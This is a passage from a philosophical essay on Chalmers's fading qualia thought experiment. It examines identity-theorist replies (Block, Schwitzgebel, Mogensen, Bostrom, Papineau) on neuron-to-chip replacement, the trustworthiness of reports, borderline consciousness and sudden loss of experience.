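The author considers one possible exception, the patient's own experience. If Dave's apple stays red when the switch flips, perhaps he has evidence for organizational invariance that nobody else can have. But he couldn't retain that evidence, because he would now believe the apple had always looked red even if it had turned blue.

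We could still prefer the broader principle because it is simpler. The essay's author accepts that simplicity arguably favors it, but points out that simplicity also favors functionalism over its rivals directly, so if simplicity is our reason for believing the principle, we don't need the thought experiment about the surgery and the basketball game. This seems a little too quick, since a thought experiment can show us how complicated a theory is. Chalmers's cases show that the identity theorist has to add an exception to the rule that attentive people know how things look to them. That can reasonably lower her confidence in her theory before anyone makes a report, but she has to weigh it against whatever else supports the theory.

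The same calculation supports Schwitzgebel's complaint that Chalmers's argument can't persuade people who doubt Robot's reports. The table shows how much they should learn from different subjects if they take identity theory seriously. The figures for Dave are invented.

| Who says "the uniforms look vivid" | Chance of saying so if his experience is vivid | Chance of saying so if it is faded or absent | Likelihood ratio |
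|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Joe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dave's words are informative because anything that dims a normal person's experience, such as drowsiness or an injury to the visual cortex, usually also changes the signals that produce his reports. Joe's chips send the usual signals no matter what he experiences. So a doubter who gives no weight to Robot's claims has the same reason to give none to Joe's. She can't conclude that Joe's experience has faded, but his insistence that it hasn't shouldn't persuade her.

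### Whether acceptance undermines the science

The identity theory depends on experiments that link experience to brain activity, such as those on MT+, and the experimenters learned about their subjects' experience largely from what the subjects said. If an identity theorist distrusts Joe's reports, she needs a reason to keep trusting the subjects' reports.

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, develop the difficulty into a general argument about testing theories of consciousness. An experiment produces a set of data, $o$. Part of it, such as a brain scan, comes from inside the subject, and the theory uses this to predict which experiences the subject could be having, a set written $\mathrm{pred}(o)$. Another part consists of reports or other behavior, from which the experimenter infers an experience, $\mathrm{inf}(o)$. The theory fails the test if the inferred experience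 isn't among the predicted ones:

$$\mathrm{inf}(o) \notin \mathrm{pred}(o).$$

Suppose we substitute a second system that gives the same report but works differently inside, so that the sets of experiences the theory predicts for the two systems, $\mathrm{pred}(o)$ and $\mathrm{pred}(o')$, don't overlap. Because the reports match, the experimenter infers the same experience in both. That experience can't belong to both sets, so the theory fails for at least one system. If such a substitution exists for every possible report, then either the theory is false or every inference from reports is mistaken. Kleiner and Hoel prove that one does exist for every report, provided that the theory makes some incompatible predictions and that internal workings can vary freely while reports stay the same. They give artificial neural networks as an example, since we can often replace one network with another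 that has different internal connections and produces the same output.

A theorist could avoid this by making the predictions depend on the reports, for instance by defining conscious contents as whatever a subject can report. Kleiner and Hoel show that such a theory is either already false or unfalsifiable, because no experiment could reveal a mismatch.

Replacing Dave with Robot is this kind of substitution. They give the same reports, but identity theory predicts that Dave experiences a vivid basketball game and Robot experiences nothing. So anyone who trusts both reports has to reject the theory.

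Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that some theories avoid this problem, because a substitution counts against a theory only if it changes the theory's prediction, and many changes to a system's workings don't. He describes two tollbooth circuits, one with feedback and one without, that go through the same cycle of eight states but label the states differently. A theory on which feedback matters, such as integrated information theory, can make different predictions for the two. A functionalist theory that considers only how the states relate to inputs, outputs and one another makes the same prediction for both, so the substitution doesn't count against it.

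The identity theorist can't use this defense, because her predictions depend on what realizes the functional states and so change when chips replace neurons. The defense also protects less than it seems to. Ganesh's proof treats any two systems that match in all their inputs and outputs as having the same functional structure, but Chalmers's principle requires much more than matching inputs and outputs. Chalmers also has to discount some reports, such as those of a perfect actor, because of what happens inside the system that produces them. He and the identity theorist disagree about which internal differences make a report untrustworthy.

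### Which reports she can keep

The identity theorist's best answer to Kleiner and Hoel is that an inference from a report should also depend on what produced the report. Kleiner and Hoel consider a version that bases inferences on a subject's biological similarity to us and so restricts tests to humans. They object that this version implies that the behavior of nonhumans carries no information about experience, which is an extremely strong claim. If a complex animal acted as though it were in pain and the theory implied that it felt none, we would have to believe the theory.

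She doesn't have to go so far, because she can give reports and behavior more weight the more closely the processes behind them resemble ours. An octopus has a nervous system very different from ours, but it still has neurons. On Block's electrochemical proposal, she could give its behavior a lot of weight and Robot's little. Kleiner and Hoel also mention that artificial networks have developed structures resembling those in brains, including cells that map space in a grid. A functionalist will give that resemblance more weight than someone who thinks the biological mechanism matters.

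Their other objection is more serious. Even if we test only human beings, the internal data might vary within a human brain while the reports stay the same, especially when researchers apply magnetic pulses to it. Suppose a pulse disrupted the state that an identity theorist equated with seeing motion, but the subject still reported motion. The theorist could say the subject was wrong, as she says of Joe. But if she said that every time, no experiment could count against her theory.

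To keep her theory testable, she should generally trust reports from attentive people with normal brains over her identity claims. If such a person still reports motion after the state she identified with that experience has gone, she should conclude that she picked the wrong state. She can then revise particular identity claims while still doubting Joe. Block would find this rule harder to adopt without exceptions, because he believes that normal people experience more than they can report, as in Sperling's experiments with letters. He needs other evidence to show that the reports are incomplete in those cases.

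However, her reason for trusting normal human reports depends on her theory. She thinks that in Dave's brain the experience produces the signal that leads to his report. But she learned which brain states go with which experiences by believing people like Dave. According to the essay on Vacchablogga, if a rational being can be systematically wrong about its experience because of what it is made of, it isn't obvious how we can know that we aren't such beings. Natural selection can't rule this out, since a creature that is wrong leaves as many offspring as a functionally identical one that is right.

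The author also doubts that we have much evidence that people judge their experience accurately, because we mostly find out what people experience by asking them. If all human beings were badly wrong about their experience but had the same functional organization, they would say just what they say now. So a defender of organizational invariance, like the identity theorist, has to assume that people are generally right about their experience. He extends this assumption to every functional isomorph, and she extends it only to brains like ours, which is all that experiments on human beings require.

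The author suggests that we may have a practical reason to accept the broader principle, since we can't build a theory of consciousness if we know nothing about our own experience. But the narrower principle serves that purpose equally well. The author also warns against relying on a working assumption outside research. If chemists had to assume something about a drug to develop it, that would be no reason to swallow it before anyone had tested it. Someone deciding whether to have her neurons replaced would be in a worse position, because all the previous patients would tell her that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true.

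## Loss without a mistaken subject: indeterminate and sudden disappearance

Block accepts Joe's error, and Schwitzgebel argues that Chalmers hasn't shown it to be absurd. Mogensen instead argues that an identity theorist can deny that anyone in the replacement series makes this error. He grants Chalmers that conscious people generally judge their own experience correctly, and he supposes with the identity theorist that Robot feels nothing. But he doesn't think anyone between Dave and Robot must have a paler experience than Dave. It may just become indeterminate whether they still have Dave's experience.

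### The statue at the Lyceum

Suppose someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping its shape, until no bronze is left. At some point in the process it is indeterminate whether the object is still a bronze, and therefore whether it is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of Plato.

Mogensen thinks the replacement series could work the same way. He supposes that Dave's whole experience of the basketball game, which he calls E, is one overall pattern of activity across Dave's brain. He bases this on Dehaene's view that conscious experience goes with large, synchronized assemblies of neurons that share information. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why silicon couldn't do this.) A different experience would be a different pattern, but the pattern never changes because the chips do just what the neurons did. Only the material changes, so it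 becomes less and less clear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity.

Early in the series, the subject definitely has E. Later, it is indeterminate whether he has E, and he definitely has no other experience. By the end, he definitely has no experience.

For a subject in the middle of Mogensen's series, it is indeterminate whether he is having any experience at all. This is different from having an indefinite experience. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel points out that you can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, and you are certainly having an experience when you do.

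### A short series

Philosophers disagree about how to reason with vague words. According to supervaluationists, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose there are only three acceptable ways to make "brain activity" precise, which require at least 30, 50 or 70 percent of the active parts to be neurons. I invented these figures, and a realistic series would have billions of members and far more ways to make the term precise.

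| Subject | Neurons left | Has E if the line is 30% | Has E if the line is 50% | Has E if the line is 70% | "He has E" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (Dave) | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
| X2 | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
| X3 | 60% | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| X4 | 40% | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| X5 | 20% | No | No | No | False |
| X6 (Robot) | 0% | No | No | No | False |

Across the table, the statement that the subject has E holds on three sharpenings, then two, then one, then none, but nobody has a dimmer experience than Dave. Some supervaluationists say that a statement is truer the more sharpenings it holds on, and Mogensen suggests that consciousness degrades gradually in this sense.

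It isn't true of any particular step that experience disappears there. "X3 has E and X4 doesn't" holds only if the line is drawn at 50 percent, so it isn't true, and the same goes for every other pair. But "someone in the series has E and the next subject doesn't" holds on all three sharpenings, because each puts the cutoff somewhere, so supervaluationists have to call it true. In *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, Christopher Mole explains that they need this odd combination to solve the paradox of the heap. It lets them reject the claim that a single grain never makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, without having to identify a heap that would stop being one if it lost a grain.

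The table also shows why nobody in the series breaks the accuracy premise. If the line is 50 percent, X3 has exactly the vivid experience he describes. If it is 70 percent, he has no experience, like Robot, so there is no subject to be mistaken. No sharpening makes him a conscious person who misdescribes his experience.

X3 may still insist that he is definitely conscious, which isn't true. Mogensen doesn't see why this should worry anyone who already accepts that Robot would say the same. The accuracy premise rests on observation, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of borderline consciousness.

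The same reasoning makes the switch between neurons and chips less troubling. If a surgeon switched a subject from one point in the series to another, the subject's colors wouldn't turn pale. On each sharpening, his experience would either stay the same or stop. People can't notice an interruption while they have no experience.

### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many people, including Chalmers, Searle and Tye, share the intuition that there must be a fact about whether Joe feels anything, however dim his experience. Mogensen replies that philosophers have offered few explicit arguments for this intuition, and that evolution makes it hard to maintain. Single-celled organisms became human beings through billions of years of small changes. If consciousness has no borderline cases, then at some point an unconscious creature had a conscious child, unless everything is conscious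 or nothing is.

Godfrey-Smith describes one route to the same conclusion in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021). Many philosophers in the later twentieth century thought that experience is just what it feels like to be a system that perceives, remembers and controls its behavior. If so, experience would have emerged gradually as these abilities did. Identity theorists reject this account, but brains also evolved gradually, so their view suggests the same thing.

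Mogensen's better argument is that "brain activity" is an obviously vague term. Anyone who identifies experience with brain activity should therefore already expect borderline cases of experience, and an opponent who simply assumes there are none comes close to assuming that identity theory is false. So borderline consciousness adds little to what the identity theorist already has to accept. If Mogensen needed nothing else, his answer would be easier to accept than Joe's error.

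### Replacing only the visual neurons

Mogensen also needs the pattern to persist or disappear as a whole. Otherwise, if the surgeon replaced only the visual neurons, Joe might lose his visual experience without noticing while keeping his hearing and his headache, and Chalmers's argument would be just as strong as before.

To prevent this, Mogensen relies on what he calls neural holism. The brain activity that carries the roar of the crowd is a conscious experience only because it belongs to a larger pattern that ties it to everything else Dave is experiencing. Joe therefore can't keep his hearing and lose his sight. If the larger pattern still counts as brain activity, he has all of Dave's experience, including what Dave sees. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of Dave's experience.

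This is compatible with a stroke leaving someone blind but still able to hear, because after the stroke her remaining neurons form a different pattern, one without visual information. In Joe, the chips still supply that information, so the pattern stays the same.

Phenomenal holism is the view that your total experience at a given moment is more fundamental than its parts, and that a particular sound or pain is conscious only as part of the whole. This would explain why everything you experience at one time seems to belong to a single experience. Phenomenal holism implies neural holism if the identity theorist equates the total experience with the total neural pattern and the parts of the experience with the parts of the pattern. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some reservations, so he can't easily object to it.

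Rejecting holism in favor of a local theory of visual experience like Lamme's would still weaken the accuracy premise, since such a theory lets healthy people have experiences they can't report. Mogensen concludes that the argument faces a problem whether or not holism is true. He admits that a defender might avoid this problem, since the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory. But Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is too modest for Lee's objections to apply.

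Holism and its rejection both weaken Chalmers's argument, but holism helps the identity theorist more. If a small region of visual cortex is enough for visual experience, then replacing that region with chips should remove the experience. Joe would be blind without knowing it, and the identity theorist would again have to defend the claim that he is mistaken, though against a weaker premise. Block faces this problem because he accepts a local theory much like Lamme's, so he can't avoid it as Mogensen does.

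Holism also has a strange consequence for those who think neurons matter. If the visual neurons were a fifth of the total and chips replaced them all, Joe would be in the position of X2 in the table. He would definitely have Dave's whole experience, including the red of the uniforms. An identity theorist impressed by the evidence about MT+ would expect the experience of motion to disappear along with the motion area. If she thinks experience requires electrochemical signaling, she must explain why the visual part can do without it as long as enough neurons remain elsewhere. Holism lets her avoid saying that Joe is mistaken about his experience, but only if she gives up the idea that each kind of experience depends on the particular tissue that seems to produce it.

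### Ever-fainter handwriting

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think every vague statement is either true or false. On their view, "bald" has an exact boundary that we can't discover, and so does "brain activity." The loss of one particular neuron would then turn a brain into something that isn't a brain. If Joe has all of Dave's experience up to that point, his experience vanishes in a single step, which is the sudden loss that Chalmers rules out.

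Mogensen thinks the epistemicist needn't be embarrassed, and he uses an example to explain why. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing fades gradually, but every sentence, however faint, describes the socks as bright yellow.

Experiences also represent things. Dave's experience represents a bright yellow jersey, though it isn't itself yellow. Mogensen suggests that replacing neurons might gradually diminish the experience without changing what it represents, as pressing more lightly on a pencil makes the writing fainter without changing what it says. Joe would then see the jersey as just as bright as Dave does until the last step. The sudden loss at that step would not require a break in the laws of nature, since the pencil case doesn't require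 one either.

Joe may not notice that his experience is wearing away, because it is hard to attend to an experience apart from what it represents. If you try to concentrate on your experience of the blue sky, you usually end up concentrating on the blue of the sky. Joe would be right about everything he can easily attend to.

This works well for colors and less well for the headache. Chalmers's Joe has only the mildest twinge and calls it a throbbing pain. If the strength of a pain is part of what the pain represents, such as how badly something is wrong in the head, it can stay the same while the experience fades. If strength is instead a feature of the experience itself, then a fading experience is a weaker pain, and Joe is wrong about it. Mogensen would say that Joe's mistake isn't baffling, because people have poor access to such features. That seems right for subtle features, but the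 strength of a headache is among the easiest to notice. So the identity theorist may still have to accept that Joe is partly mistaken.

### A model of sudden collapse

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss in another way. They think philosophers too readily assume that small changes in a system's parts can produce only small changes in the whole. A system often spends most of its time near a stable equilibrium, a state it returns to after a small disturbance, but a tiny change in its parts can make that equilibrium disappear.

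Mogensen describes their example. Let $H$ be the vividness of a person's experience, and let $L$ correspond to the number of active neurons. ($L$ can be negative, so it must be a rescaled count.) Vividness changes over time according to the equation

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5 = H\left[\left(L + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) - \left(H^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The second form is the same equation rearranged. Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is 0, which happens when $H = 0$ or when the two terms in the square brackets are equal. In the second case,

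$$H^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \pm \sqrt{L + \tfrac{1}{4}}.$$

The plus sign gives the upper equilibrium, where the person is vividly conscious. It exists only if $L$ is at least $-1/4$, because a negative number has no real square root. When $L$ is exactly $-1/4$, $H^2$ is $1/2$ and $H$ is about 0.71. If $L$ falls below $-1/4$, the expression in square brackets is negative at every positive level of vividness, so $H$ declines toward 0, the only equilibrium left.

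The minus sign gives a tipping point. If something pushes vividness below it, experience fades to nothing, and otherwise it recovers.

| $L$ | Upper equilibrium | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | None |
| 0 | 1.00 | None |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | None | None |

Sebastián and Martínez say that when the upper equilibrium disappears, the system drops abruptly and experience is suddenly extinguished. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness follows an equation like this, and say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. His own comparison with handwriting at least relies on something we already know about sentences.

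He also objects that $H$ still passes through every value on its way to 0, and that the equation alone doesn't imply that it falls quickly. Suppose that replacing all 100 billion neurons would lower $L$ by 1, so that each replacement lowers it by $10^{-11}$. If $L$ is at $-1/4$ and the surgeon replaces one more neuron and then stops, vividness stays near 0.71 for a while before it collapses. The collapse takes about $\pi/(2\sqrt{10^{-11}})$, or half a million units of time. If the unit is a millisecond, Joe's experience fades for about eight minutes without his noticing.

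In the model, a certain level of vividness abruptly stops being stable. Mogensen points out that stability isn't a magnitude, so this change is no exception to Chalmers's claim that one magnitude always depends continuously on another. Someone might reply that a person is conscious only while some quantity is at a stable level. That quantity can't be vividness, since anyone whose experience has any vividness is conscious, and it is hard to say what else it could be.

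The numbers in the table raise two more problems. The first is that vividness falls before the tipping point as well as after it. If Dave starts with $L = 0$, the subject at the tipping point has lost 29 percent of Dave's vividness and reports no loss. If Dave starts with $L = 2$, that subject has exactly half of Dave's vividness, like Joe at the basketball game. The second problem is that starting Dave close to the tipping point would reduce the fading, but a modest disturbance could then take him past it and leave him unconscious.

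The other problem is that the model allows two stable outcomes when $L$ is between $-1/4$ and 0. Suppose $L$ is $-0.2$ for two patients. The first has only lost neurons, and his vividness is 0.85. The second lost more neurons, so his vividness fell to 0 and stayed there after the surgeon restored some of them. The two may now have the same neurons, chips and functional organization. An identity theorist has to say which physical difference between them makes one conscious and the other not, and the model doesn't supply one.

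### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006) proposes that Joe has the same kind of experience as Dave but less of it. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences that feel exactly alike, not one shared experience. Otherwise, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering to the world, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state happened to exist in another galaxy.

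Bostrom then argues that the number of experiences needn't be a whole number. He assumes for simplicity that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. He considers a computer whose components each give the right output only 99 percent of the time, but on one occasion all happen to get everything right. If the components were perfectly reliable, the computer would certainly be running the program. If their outputs were random, it would only be matching the program by coincidence. Between these extremes, there is no more reason to think one part of the experience exists than another, and a sharp cutoff would be arbitrary. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience declines smoothly as the components become less reliable, so a system might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

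If this happened to Joe, his reds wouldn't turn pink and his headache would hurt as much as Dave's. He would have less pain than Dave only in the sense that one person in pain involves less pain than two. The quality of his experience wouldn't change, so he wouldn't be wrong about anything.

An identity theorist can't adopt this proposal as it stands, because it depends on unreliable components and Joe's chips are as reliable as his neurons. If we keep the assumption about computers, Robot should have just as much experience as Dave. The identity theorist would instead need to say that the amount of experience depends on the amount of neural tissue taking part, much as a glass contains less water if you replace half the water with something else. That view is possible, but Bostrom's argument doesn't support it.

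Mogensen thinks the proposal fails for another reason. If having less experience never changes its quality, then Robot has an experience like Dave's and is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the final step, then a vivid experience vanishes all at once, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's rejection of sudden loss. This seems a little unfair to Bostrom, because on his view the last step removes only a minute amount of experience, rather than causing the huge drop that Chalmers finds arbitrary. That step is also very much like the last line of the handwriting, which Mogensen defends.

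The larger difficulty is understanding what half a headache could be if it hurts just as much as a whole one. Bostrom mentions an alternative, on which it is indeterminate whether the computer is running the program, and fractions describe such cases more precisely. That would bring his view close to Mogensen's. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, allow both indeterminate cases and cases intermediate between no subject and one. People who can't make sense of fractions of a mind may well find Joe's error easier to accept, since they know what it is to be wrong.

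### Whether our concepts settle the question

Each of these proposals allows the identity theorist to say that Robot definitely has no experience. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, David Papineau doubts that there is a fact of the matter even about Robot. He imagines a silicon double of a human being and asks whether it feels pain when someone pricks it. In people, pain always occurs with a certain physical state and with the causal organization that this state realizes. The double has the organization without the physical state, and it will say that it is in pain whether or not it is.

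Papineau thinks that even God couldn't say whether the double is in pain, because nothing has ever fixed which of the two properties our concept of pain refers to. He borrows a comparison from Block. An Arctic people had a word for whale oil, and traders later introduced a petroleum product that looked the same and did the same job. The word applied to the new product if it referred to anything that looked and worked like whale oil, but not if it referred to a substance with a certain origin or chemistry. Probably nothing in the way people had used the word settled which it referred to.

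Mogensen has a different kind of vagueness in mind. He thinks it is unclear how much of a system must be neural for it to count as a brain, just as it is unclear how much hair a man can have and still be bald. Papineau thinks it is unclear whether neurons are what matters at all.

Most people feel there is a further question of whether the double is really in pain. Papineau thinks they feel this because they imagine pain as an extra property on top of the physical and organizational ones, which a materialist has no reason to do. In his view the double's own condition is definite, but it is unsettled whether our word "pain," or even "conscious," covers it. Peter Carruthers makes a similar point about animals in *The Negative Semantic Argument*. He argues that nothing in the way we apply the concept of consciousness to ourselves fixes its boundary, so anyone who draws one is stipulating it.

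*Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) raises several problems for the argument and concludes that it fails. José Luis Bermúdez argued that Papineau contradicts himself, because if pain is identical to a material property, there must be some property that "pain" definitely refers to. Mole offers Papineau a reply, using the example of a multinational that buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere. If it is unsettled whether the new beer is still Jones's beer, then it was already unsettled before the sale which property the name referred to. Yet people in the pub before the sale could correctly say "this is Jones's beer." Likewise, "pain" refers to some material property however we make the word precise, but which property it refers to depends on how we do so.

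This means that "Joe is wrong about his experience" isn't true, because it is false if "experience" refers to functional organization. But it may still be true if "experience" refers to a neural state, so the problem of the half-replaced subject returns on that reading, and the identity theorist would need Mogensen's answer or one like it. She would also have to stop saying that experience *is* a neural state, since on Papineau's view that is no truer than the functionalist's claim. If she instead accepted that Joe is mistaken, she could at least keep her theory.

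The practical consequences are uncomfortable too. Some materialists, including Papineau, think that we can't work out the physical nature of experience just by analyzing our concepts. Jonathan Birch (2022) finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that, on their view, "phenomenal consciousness" is radically indeterminate between a neural property distinctive of mammals and a functional property that many more beings share. We ordinarily give a conscious being's interests priority over those of a similar being that isn't conscious. If Papineau is right, a doctor could learn everything about Joe and still not know whether his headache deserved treatment.
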